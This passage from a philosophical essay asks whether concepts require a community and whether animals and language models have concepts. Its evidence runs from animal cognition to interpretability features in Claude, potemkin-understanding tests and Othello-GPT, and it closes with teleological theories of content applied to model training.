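The sceptic can still ask what makes it true that Crusoe was trying to pick out dogs, and not dogs plus any foxes seen at dusk. Her readiness to withdraw judgements in daylight is part of an answer, and so, perhaps, is the natural difference between dogs and foxes, but neither is a complete answer. A community has to rely on the same things once it admits that everybody can be wrong. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore hard to hold together. If correctness is agreement, there is a difference between being right and seeming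 right for each member of a community, but not for the community as a whole. If correctness is more than agreement, whatever else it involves seems to be available to Crusoe too.

### Animals that notice their mistakes

The lifelong Crusoe is hypothetical, but many real creatures learn without language. Some ants carry their dead out of the nest. They recognise a corpse by an acid it gives off, and they will also carry out a living ant that has the acid on it, with no sign in their behaviour that they ever notice the mistake.

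The philosopher Colin Allen thinks that we need more than this before we credit an animal with a concept. He proposed in 1999 that we may reasonably say that an animal has the concept of a tree, for example, if it

- systematically tells some trees from some things that aren't trees,
- can detect some of its own errors in doing so, and
- can learn to do it better as a result of detecting them.

Allen presents these conditions as evidence, not as a definition. Blood on a man's socks is a good reason to suspect him of murder, but it isn't part of what makes someone a murderer. Parellada replies that the comparison fails because we already know what murder is but don't yet know what an animal's concept would be. He thinks Allen has in effect proposed what should count as an animal's concept.

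Vervet monkeys are the usual example. They have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and those that hear a call respond appropriately, for instance by climbing a tree at the leopard call. Young vervets sometimes give the wrong call but improve with time. Vervets also gradually stop listening to an individual that keeps raising false alarms. But they keep calling long after their companions have seen the predator, and a mother will warn her offspring of a danger she has watched it notice. Parellada concludes that vervets satisfy Allen's conditions but have no beliefs about the beliefs of others. If he is right, they have concepts by Allen's test but not by Davidson's.

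Vervets live in groups, so we can't tell from their case whether a creature could correct itself without help from others. Kristin Andrews gives better examples in *Metacognition, Agency, and Errors*, on The Brains Blog. An orangutan called Siti was about to bite into a rattan stem four leaves down from the tip, when the right place was three leaves down. Without being told she was wrong, she paused with her mouth open, looked at the tip, moved up one leaf and bit there. Andrews thinks an animal that corrects its own mistakes grasps a norm, even if it has no beliefs about its beliefs.

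This is an anecdote, and a reader of the blog warned that it is easy to pick out human-like moments from animals' lives. A study by Robert Hampton and Benjamin Hampstead, which Andrews describes, offers some experimental support. A monkey matching pictures on a screen was usually right when it touched the screen gently, but right only about half the time, as if guessing, when it hit the screen hard, so its behaviour reflected how likely it was to be wrong. But Siti slipped in carrying out a task, not by taking one thing for another, so her story is better evidence that an animal can notice a mistake than that it has any particular concept. Young orangutans also learn much of what they know about food from their mothers, so although Siti corrected herself, the standard she met may not have been hers alone.

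Glock's test for having a concept is whether a creature's discriminations can be assessed as correct or incorrect. This test alone is easy to pass, since we can also assess a smoke alarm this way. Allen's conditions are a useful supplement because they require the animal to detect its errors. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* (Glock 2000) argues that animals can have simple thoughts, and rejects Davidson's claim that belief requires the concept of belief. Glock adds that our words describe these thoughts poorly. When we say that a dog believes the cat is up the tree, "cat" and "tree" have connections to many other concepts that nothing in the dog's behaviour reflects.

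Philosophers who tie concepts to language don't deny these observations. Davidson accepted that animals make fine discriminations and learn from their failures, but he denied that an animal must think it was wrong in order to change its behaviour after a failure. Brandom requires animals to draw inferences and give reasons, as he does the parrot that says "red". According to Nelson's *The Nonlinguistic Mind* (2024), he compares animals' responses to their surroundings with iron rusting in moist air. That comparison is unfair to Siti, because iron can't stop, examine its surroundings and change what it does.

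Nelson accepts that having concepts requires taking part in social practices with norms, but he argues that some animals do so without language. His main example is the pant grunt, a sound a chimpanzee makes to submit to one of higher rank. A chimpanzee commits itself to a place in the hierarchy by grunting or failing to grunt, and the others can draw conclusions from this and hold it responsible. Nelson also argues that if acquiring concepts required language, nobody could ever acquire any. The pant grunt is a good example of being answerable to others without words. However, a commitment about rank is very different from a judgement that something is a dog, and Nelson would need examples of animals that hold one another to judgements of that kind.

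Observation alone can't settle this dispute, as Parellada says, because Allen and Davidson disagree about what counts as a concept. But the animal cases do give a reason to doubt premise 3. If a thinker only has to discover that it was wrong and do better next time, a creature could in principle meet the requirement on its own. Davidson and Brandom can deny that animals have concepts only by requiring more than premise 2 does, namely that the thinker understand what error is or be able to answer for its judgements.

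### Origin, assessment and accountability

The claim that concepts require a community thus runs together three conditions that we can test separately.

The origin condition is the weakest. It requires that the standards a thinker uses come from a community. Hamlyn's argument supports it, since on his view it is enough to have taken part in a public understanding at some point. Burge's example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh supports it better. The patient is wrong by a standard that doctors maintain and that he relies on when he uses their word. He isn't wrong by his own habits, because he has consistently used the word for aches of that kind. Much of what people think about arthritis, black holes or contracts depends on other people in this way. Crusoe's thoughts about foxes don't, so the origin condition holds for many of our concepts but isn't necessary for having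 concepts at all.

The assessment condition is that others can judge the thinker's applications right or wrong. Wittgenstein's diary is a strong argument for a weaker version of this condition, which requires only that others could judge the applications if they were there. Crusoe satisfies the weaker version, because a visitor could learn what her marks mean and point out the mistaken ones. Kripke's solution needs a stronger version, in which other people actually make such judgements, and Boghossian's objections count against that version.

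Although this condition is stronger in one way, a thinker can satisfy it without satisfying the origin condition, as Crusoe does. Even together, the two conditions are not enough for having a concept. People built pocket calculators to their own standard of addition and can tell when one gives a wrong answer, but few would say that a calculator has the concept of addition.

Under the accountability condition, the thinker must also be answerable for her applications of a concept and respond to correction *as* correction. A child who calls a fox a dog may stop because her father frowned, or because she accepts that she was wrong. Her later behaviour shows the difference. If she takes the correction as a correction, she will also reconsider the "dog" she saw in the same place yesterday, and she will use what she has learnt when her father isn't there. She may also keep to her judgement if she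 has a good reason to think her father is wrong.

Brandom's account of commitment supports this condition most directly, and the teachers and pupils in Pettit's account meet it. Davidson supports part of it, since nobody can accept that they were wrong without some idea of being wrong. These arguments establish that a thinker must be accountable if she is to make claims, give reasons and be someone whose word others can rely on, but not that she must be accountable to anyone before she can mistake a fox for a dog.

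## Whether language models have the capacities

If Crusoe can mistake a fox for a dog with nobody to correct her, a language model could in principle have the concept DOG without anyone correcting it. On the capacity account, whether it does depends on whether it can pass the six tests for DOG, from recognising dogs to carrying over what it learns about them from one task to another.

Test scores alone are a poor guide to capacities like these. In their 2026 review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations. The other calculates d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. On a test, the table gets 83 per cent of the answers right and the formula 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. But the table gives no answer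 for a time that isn't in it. A capacity covers untried cases too, so the program with the formula has the wider capacity despite its lower score. To tell which kind of program a language model resembles, researchers can give it questions unlike those in its training text or examine its internal workings.

### Recognition and the Golden Gate Bridge

A language model's internal workings are hard to interpret because the model distinguishes far more features than it has units. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model represents features as overlapping directions, so one unit may contribute to hundreds of them. The overlap causes some interference, but it is tolerable because any one text involves only a few features.

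In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an attempt to separate the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity* how they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity x halfway through the model as a sum:

x ≈ b + f<sub>1</sub>(x)d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>(x)d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>(x)d<sub>n</sub>

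Each d is a direction, each f(x) is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalised the autoencoder for any difference between the sum and x and for the total strength of the active features, so it learnt to represent each x with few features. The largest version had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at once, and about 65 per cent never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. The sum captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activity, so the features may have missed some of what the model was doing.

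One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested whether it was specific to the bridge by having a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand texts that activated it, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all the strongest activations came from references to the bridge. Weaker ones also came from similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both observations can be true if weak activations are much more common than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues say that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, which is a reason to judge the feature by those.

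A feature must also be sensitive, responding reliably whenever its subject comes up. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that this was harder to measure. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and the bridge feature was the most active each time. It also responded to photographs, although the autoencoder had learnt only from text.

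A feature could pass both tests and still have no effect on what the model writes, so the researchers also changed its value directly, a technique called steering. When asked about its physical form, Claude 3 Sonnet normally replied that it had none. With the feature held at ten times its highest normal value, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* also reports that the model's replies began to focus on the bridge when researchers turned the feature up. This is good evidence that the feature can affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence about what it ordinarily does, because it never reaches ten times its normal maximum without intervention. Removing the feature and finding that the model could no longer answer questions about the bridge would be closer to the test for grammatical number that Millière and Buckner describe.

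Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has something that works like a concept. It uses a single representation for many descriptions and pictures of one thing, and that representation affects the output. They call this conceptual understanding, and add two more demanding kinds. A model has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects features into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can keep track of changes. It has principled understanding if it replaces many memorised facts with a compact rule that unifies them. An example is the network that learnt modular addition by treating numbers as angles.

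On the capacity account, the feature is part of what Kenny calls the vehicle of a capacity, not the concept itself. Alcohol is similarly the vehicle of whisky's power to intoxicate. Finding the feature helps to explain why the model can recognise references to the bridge. The bridge isn't a very good stand-in for DOG, though, since it is one object and not a kind. Other features in the same model were more general. One responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, which suggests something like TRANSIT INFRASTRUCTURE.

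Another feature responded to errors in computer code. It was active when programs in three languages contained the misspelt variable "rihgt", but not when an English sentence contained the same misspelling. It also responded to division by zero, where nothing is misspelt. When the researchers increased its activity while the model was reading a correct program, the model wrote an error message. The feature therefore responds to something less superficial than spelling, much as people who call the surgically altered dog a dog go by something other than its looks.

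### What a feature misses

Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature, found by Tarng and colleagues in 2025, that responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to code that draws eyes when run. But a list of inputs that activate a feature leaves out any that should activate it but don't.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a test for this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected fifteen passages that activated it, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated it. They tested features that a million-feature autoencoder had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Most features did well, but of 1,347 that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

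Flaws in the new passages don't explain the failures. People who didn't know where each passage came from rated 79 per cent of those that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of those that had activated it. But the researchers had already excluded most of the features they sampled, because the features were too rare or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, so the results may not hold for features in general.

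A model may be sensitive to cases that one of its features misses. Tian and colleagues mention a problem called absorption, in which a general feature for mathematics stays inactive because a more specific one for algebra is active instead. A feature for dogs might stay inactive for spaniels because the model has a separate spaniel feature. If that feature leads to the same conclusions, the model still treats spaniels as dogs. Tian and colleagues also point out that these features are approximations that the autoencoder has learnt, not parts of the model as its units are. A feature's failure to respond is therefore a reason to test the model itself, for instance by asking it about spaniels.

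### Inference from text

A model with DOG must also be able to work out what follows from the fact that something is a dog, and text may be a good place to learn this. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argued in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that the meaning of a word lies largely in how its concept relates to others. In their example, a postage stamp doesn't have to be made of paper, or even be visible, and ants could use a scent as a stamp. Something is a stamp because of its connection with payment, letters and delivery, and people's writing contains many traces of that connection.

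Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. If the octopus had to find a coconut, knowing which words go with "coconut" wouldn't help it. Piantadosi and Hill reply that the octopus lacks only some aspects of the concept. That is convincing for POSTAGE STAMP, but less so for COCONUT or DOG, since people who have those concepts can normally pick out coconuts and dogs. A model that also takes images as input is in a better position than the octopus.

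Beckmann and Queloz describe how a model could make the connections. Strong activity in a feature for cats can activate features for mammals and pointed ears later in the network, because training has adjusted the weights between them. But it's unclear whether this is inference or only association. Millière and Buckner contrast a computation that depends on its particular content, such as producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", with one that works the same way whatever the content. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found a clear case of the second kind in a network they had trained on small programs. It learnt to follow chains in which one variable takes its value from another, whichever variables and values were involved.

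Models trained on ordinary text are less consistent. Millière and Buckner report evidence that such models can form a general mechanism for syllogisms, but that factual knowledge elsewhere in the model can override it. People accept bad arguments more readily if the conclusion is believable, and Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models do too. This weakness doesn't show that language models can't make inferences, since most people share it and still make them.

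### Defining a concept and using it

The most direct challenge to models' mastery of concepts concerns whether a model that can state what a concept covers can also apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) first argue that a short exam can show that a person understands something because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

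They put this formally. An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to each relevant example or definition that it counts as valid and 0 to the rest, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if it is a smallest set for which the following holds of every interpretation f that a human might have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages, if it agrees with f* on a keystone but not everywhere. Such a model passes an exam that would show understanding in a person, even though it doesn't understand the concept.

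The researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They then asked the models to classify examples, write new ones under constraints, and edit examples so that the concept did or didn't apply. The examples included recent competition poems that couldn't have been in the models' training data, and posts from an online forum that behavioural scientists had labelled for biases.

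The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. The models misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples, which the researchers report as 0.55 because they doubled the rate so that 1 would mean guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't.

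This resembles the case of the woman who describes tomtits fluently and thinks they are mammals, but it is stronger evidence because the researchers asked the further questions. The result also bears on whether a thinker's abilities work together, which the researchers tested separately by having a model write an example of a concept and then asking it, in a new conversation, whether the example was a good one. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32 per cent of the time. The figure was about 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 nevertheless failed more than half the editing tasks, so a model's answers can be consistent with each other and still differ from the experts' answers.

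In another test, the models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. One model was asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly said they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. On average, the models' grades contradicted their answers about 31 per cent of the time. The models also had to write and grade slightly wrong answers, so part of this figure may come from answers that were meant to be wrong but were right.

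The formal definition of potemkin understanding is too strict. It requires a model to agree with f* in every case, and by that standard the walker who takes a fox for a dog doesn't understand DOG. The researchers treat models differently because they think models, unlike the walker, make mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But they support this with a selection of striking failures rather than test scores from people who could define the same concepts. Many students can recite the definition of a sunk cost but fail to recognise one in a story. The rhyme example is more persuasive, because hardly anyone who could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the bad rhyme would have written it.

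These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and more recent results are mixed. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models made no mistakes on short stories about lies, pretend play, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings. This task involves applying LIE and JOKE to cases, but the paper doesn't compare how well the models apply these concepts with how well they define them. The models did less well with double bluffs. In a story about where to look for a key, some considered that the shed was too obvious a hiding place and chose it anyway.

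*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports less encouraging results for reasoning. On HiToM, a benchmark that tests reasoning about what people believe, DeepSeek-R1 got 55 per cent of the answers right, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, got 69 per cent. OpenAI's o3, also a reasoning model, got 75 per cent. So writing out its reasoning sometimes helps a model apply a concept, but not always.

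### New combinations

Evans's generality constraint is hard to test on a language model, because its training data may already contain almost any combination of words that a researcher thinks of. Researchers therefore train small networks on artificial languages in which they control every sentence. For example, a word may occur only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test.

Millière and Buckner report that networks with the standard design for language models are almost perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures. Yao and Koller found in 2022 that these networks failed almost completely when they had to build new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than any in training. In 2024, another group traced much of this failure to the notation used in the tests to represent the meanings of sentences. The networks did much better when the group changed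 the notation but kept the meanings the same.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni got better results by training a network on many small, randomly generated languages, so that it learnt to work out a new language from a few examples. It was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes. Critics then showed that it failed on trivial variations, such as instructions that required more repetitions than those in its training data.

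These failures are weaker evidence against models having concepts than critics suppose. The generality constraint concerns combining familiar concepts in a familiar form, "a is G", and networks are good at that. Handling ever more deeply nested sentences is a further capacity, and a person who loses track of a sentence with five nested clauses still has the concepts in it.

A reader who is told that Rex is hungry and Tom is asleep has to remember who is hungry and who is asleep. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) provide some evidence about how language models do this. They found that on certain tasks a model adds the same abstract marker to its representations of a thing and of that thing's property. The marker doesn't depend on what the thing or the property is, as one would hope to find in a thinker that satisfies Evans's constraint.

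In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They left out every game that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, but the network still produced legal moves in those games. Using a probe, they could read the state of the board from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they changed a disc's colour in that activity, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues later found that the network represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, not as black or white. So it has at least some of the capacities that the concept MY DISC requires, and can apply them in positions that were not in its training data.

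### Thinking without a prompt

Camp required a thinker to entertain thoughts about things that are not in front of it. In one way, a model that takes only text easily meets this requirement, since it can write about dogs without ever having one in front of it. But it produces nothing until somebody gives it text, and its output is usually about the same subject as that text. Millière and Buckner cite Leonard Dung's view that language models score low on autonomy for this reason.

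A model's reply starts from a prompt, as people's thoughts often start from a question, but the prompt need not supply every concept the model uses. Suppose someone asks a model how to protect hens at night, without mentioning dogs. The model suggests a guard dog, then works out that the dog will have to grow up with the hens. The question prompted the plan, but the model brought in the concept DOG because the plan needed it.

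The reasoning that models write out before they answer is not always reliable evidence of such thoughts. Millière and Buckner report experiments in which the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. Some models even did better after training on steps that made no sense. Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose the next move, but there is no evidence that it plays out future moves to find a winning line.

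Mathematics provides stronger evidence, because a step in a proof has to support later ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

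When Barman and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to add numbers, most of its right answers came with wrong steps. The finished proof can't contain wrong steps, though Lean may have rejected many along the way. Whatever produced the proof also couldn't have copied it from training text, because it didn't exist yet. If having the concept PRIME NUMBER means being able to use it in inferences and in new combinations, it would be unreasonable to deny that whatever produced this proof has the concept.

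It is less obvious what had the understanding. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a trained model on its own, a model with tools, and a larger system that may include people. Alpöge, Claude and a proof checker form a larger system of this kind. Some of the understanding could belong to Alpöge, though his remark about the finish line suggests that much of it did not.

### Uneven success and shallow mechanisms

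The same kind of model can do advanced mathematics and fail at something a child could do. Millière and Buckner cite variations on the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. A model whose training data often included the riddle may say that the metal and feathers weigh the same even when the question gives different amounts. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, argues that models' successes and failures are unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. It suggests that these successes and failures bring out aspects of human thought that may be essential to what we mean by "concept".

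An unusual pattern of abilities isn't itself a reason to deny that a model has concepts, since bats and octopuses are unusual too. The capacity account considers each concept separately, and a model that makes mistakes about kilograms may be very good with prime numbers. But failures on the riddle count against its having HEAVIER, because they show it responding to familiar wording when the weights in the riddle have changed.

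The unevenness may arise because models use many mechanisms at once, some of them shallow. Later work on Othello-GPT suggests that it relies on what Millière and Buckner call a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict, rather than on a single consistent procedure. Its use of the board representation also seems to weaken near the end of a game, and the researchers who found this suspected that simpler rules were enough by then. Beckmann and Queloz accept that deep and shallow mechanisms coexist in a model, and think we should ask which of them it uses for a given task.

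That seems right, and it fits the capacity account, which doesn't limit how many mechanisms a capacity may depend on. A vet may recognise dogs by their outline, gait or bark, using whichever is available. But it matters what happens when the mechanisms disagree. If the outline suggests a fox and the bark a dog, the vet looks again. GPT-4o wrote a bad rhyme and correctly judged it bad when asked, but its ability to judge rhymes did not improve its ability to write them. In this respect it resembled the child who sorts dogs by sight and recites facts about "dogs" without either affecting the other. DeepSeek-R1 judged its own examples more consistently, which suggests that this was a weakness of particular models.

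### Lavender

Shea raises a different doubt. His book *Concepts at the Interface* holds that concepts connect general reasoning with special-purpose systems for sensing, moving, feeling and evaluating. For example, someone wondering whether to plant lavender by the front door can picture it there and imagine the sound of the bees. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Shea calls such episodes simulations, and a new combination of concepts can set off a new simulation.

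Fisher, in *Distinctively Human*, argues that language models fail this test. They can't see, smell or pick lavender, so they can't simulate doing so, and so lack what Shea calls "plug and play" concepts. She adds that they seem to have no long-term memory of facts about lavender, and only produce word sequences that happen to express such facts. The claim about memory is hard to reconcile with the experiments that Beckmann and Queloz review, in which researchers intervened on models and located the parts that supply facts about a sentence's subject. A model's weights store information about lavender in some form, even if that form is very different from a gardener's memories.

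The point about smelling and picking is harder to answer. Replying to Fisher in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that current models can't run the simulations that people run, but he isn't sure that they can't run any. If a model has learnt from text how similar the colours are to one another, it may have a special-purpose representation of colour that it could use in a simulation. He also thinks that "concept" is a theoretical term. We could define it so that having concepts requires the whole human apparatus, or so that general-purpose combination is enough. On the second definition, young children and some computer systems would have concepts.

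Simulation can't be necessary for every concept. A person who has never been able to smell still has LAVENDER, and it is hard to say what someone would have to see or feel to have PRIME NUMBER. The objection is stronger for concepts we mostly use in perceiving and handling things. A model that could discuss lavender at length but not recognise it in a photograph would have only part of that concept.

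### Whether a model has to be an agent

If Bulov is right that only agents have abilities, a language model that isn't an agent has no concepts, however well it does on tests.

Philosophers disagree about whether models are agents. As Millière and Buckner report, Patrick Butlin counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. By that standard, many systems that combine a language model with tools and a memory are agents. Dung thinks agency has several dimensions, and that models have more of some than of others. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have robust internal representations of the world, but leave open whether models also have stable dispositions to act. They think models' behaviour in games suggests that models have real plans, but doesn't settle the matter.

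For the capacity account, what matters is whether a model tells dogs from foxes and draws the right conclusions, and not much depends on whether we call this an exercise of "ability". Someone who insists that ability requires agency needs to say what an agent adds. Castellano's answer was that the expert who picks out rotten fruit is trying to get it right, while the machine only reacts. That is a reason to ask whether a model has any standard to meet, which is a different question from what it can do.

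### Which concepts, in which models

None of these experiments tested the concept DOG, and no single model took all the tests for any concept. The results support different conclusions about different concepts.

| Concept | Model | What it can do | What it fails at, or what remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE ERROR | Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Recognises errors in several programming languages and ignores a misleading misspelling | Whether it notices every kind of error |
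| ABAB RHYME | GPT-4o (2024) | Defines the scheme and spots a bad rhyme | Can fail to use either ability when it writes |
| LIE, JOKE | Reasoning models in a 2026 study | Apply both in short stories | Related cases such as double bluffs |
| MY DISC | Othello-GPT (2023) | Tracks discs in games unlike those in its training | Planning ahead; consistency near the end of a game |
| PRIME NUMBER | Claude (November 2026), with Alpöge and a proof checker | Draws long chains of inferences and forms new combinations | How much belongs to Claude alone |

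A current model that takes both pictures and text very probably has much of the concept DOG. It can draw the relevant inferences and combine DOG with other concepts. It can likely recognise dogs too, since Claude 3 Sonnet has features that respond to both words and photographs. It is probably weakest on odd cases that resemble familiar ones, and it may not always apply what it can say about dogs when asked to use the concept.

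## Whether training gives a model standards of its own

If a language model receives a photograph of a fox at dusk and writes "dog", people will call that a mistake. But perhaps the model has only produced the word that its weights made likely, as Castellano's fruit-sorting machine only reacts as it was designed to. Function-based accounts offer a way to say that the mistake is real, because on these accounts a state goes wrong when it fails to do what evolution or learning selected it to do. A state can fail in this way without other people and without Ginsborg's sense that a response is appropriate. If training is a kind of selection, it might be enough to give a model's states a standard to meet.

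### What hearts are for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. The leading theory in the philosophy of biology gives a historical reason. Animals still have hearts because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. The noise didn't contribute. A heart with a badly formed valve has the same history, so its function is still to pump blood even if it can't. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* stresses that a device can have a function it can't perform. Functions differ from dispositions in this way, because a heart that can't pump has no disposition to pump.

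Function-based accounts apply the same idea to processes in the brain. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex.

1. The cells' activity carries information about edges in the scene.
2. This information helped past animals to behave successfully, which is why animals still have such cells.
3. The cells therefore have the function of carrying information about edges.
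4. If they fire when there is no edge, they fail in that function and misrepresent the scene.

Selection can also happen within one life, through learning. A rat that falls ill after eating soap avoids soap from then on, and doing so becomes a purpose of its behaviour even if no earlier rat ever encountered soap. Similarly, the walker's way of recognising dogs lasted because it helped her deal with dogs. When a fox triggers it at dusk, it isn't doing what made it last. The same is true of Crusoe, whose dogs guard her hens.

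The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories treat the norms that come with functions as descriptive, not prescriptive. For example, calling a heart defective doesn't imply that it has disobeyed a rule. On this view, the word "function" doesn't bring back the "ought" that Kripke's critics rejected.

### Hoverflies and toads

Millikan used this theory to answer Kripke's sceptic in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). A male hoverfly intercepts a female by turning through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a bent version of his rule, the "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the fly is supposed to destroy itself at certain image speeds that no hoverfly has ever encountered. Both rules fit every chase so far.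 Millikan replies that following the bent rule isn't the hoverfly's purpose, because conforming to it isn't what enabled his ancestors to catch females. The notes extend this reply to arithmetic, where quadding isn't what enabled our predecessors to survive.

The ancestors' turns agreed with both rules, so Millikan has to say that only one of them explains their success. That is reasonable, since a biologist explaining the success would have no need to mention an exception that never made any difference. But it is also a preference for ordinary rules over gerrymandered ones, much as Lewis wanted, so it will be less help where two ordinary rules fit the history equally well.

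It is also hard to say exactly what a state has the function of tracking. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their surroundings are usually food. Karen Neander's theory, as Collier states it in *Seeing Past Causes*, is that a state has the content F if and only if its function is to be caused by F. Neander takes the toad's state to represent something small, dark and moving. Another view is that the state represents food, because only food kept the toad's ancestors alive. If an experimenter slides a scrap of black card past a toad and the toad snaps at it, the toad has made a mistake on the second view but not on the first.

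PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to such theories. Philosophers have offered many solutions, but *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says the consensus seems to be that none is convincing. Neander's theory was also meant to cover only low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts, as Egan notes in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. A function could therefore explain how a state can be wrong about dogs, but a thinker would still need the capacities for inference and combination to have the concept DOG.

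### Training as selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the same requirements. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

A model trained on text has no direct contact with dogs or uranium, but the people who wrote the text had such contact or learnt from others who did. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people are in a similar position with enriched uranium, since they have never been near any but can think about it because of what they have heard and read.

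For the second condition, they rely mainly on training with human ratings. If raters judge answers partly by whether they are true, internal states that help produce true answers survive this training because of the information they carry. When such a state later contributes to a false answer, it has failed in its function. The model needn't be very accurate for its states to have this function. An animal that often flees from harmless shadows still has a state whose function is to detect predators, and a model that often makes things up may still have states whose function is to track facts.

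Goldstein and Levinstein also treat training as artificial selection. They note that mutations in evolution are random, whereas a training algorithm changes the weights in the direction that reduces error, but they don't think this difference matters. The example of the rat suggests they are right, since the rat doesn't try random diets before it gives up soap. What training selects *for* matters more. People's ratings may depend on whether an answer is true, but pretraining reduces error in predicting text.

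### A predictor and a triage nurse

Patrick Butlin starts from the same kind of theory but credits pure text predictors with less. He argues that what the parts of a system represent depends on what the whole system is for, because the parts are there to help it do its job. He was writing about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, whose job was to continue texts in likely ways. That job requires information about words and their order. He concludes that GPT-3 may represent the word "skin" but not skin itself, and that it can't share the concept people use the word to express.

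GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions on one trivia test without any helpful context. Suppose it outputs the correct statement that Richard I was king of England before John. Butlin points out that it might represent the fact that John succeeded Richard, or only the fact that sentences to that effect are common. He prefers the second explanation, partly because one would expect such a model to repeat common misconceptions. He doesn't think the first explanation gains support from people's ability to use the model to find things out. On his view, what a device's states represent depends only on the purpose that guided its making, not on uses that people discover later.

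A chatbot that does the work of a triage nurse has to work out what is wrong with a patient and whether he should go to hospital. It has to keep track of, say, a red patch on his calf, and if it gets the patch wrong, its advice will probably be wrong too. It receives only text, but its success depends on the state of the patient's leg. Butlin thinks such a system could represent skin, and could have concepts if it could also recombine its representations as Evans required.

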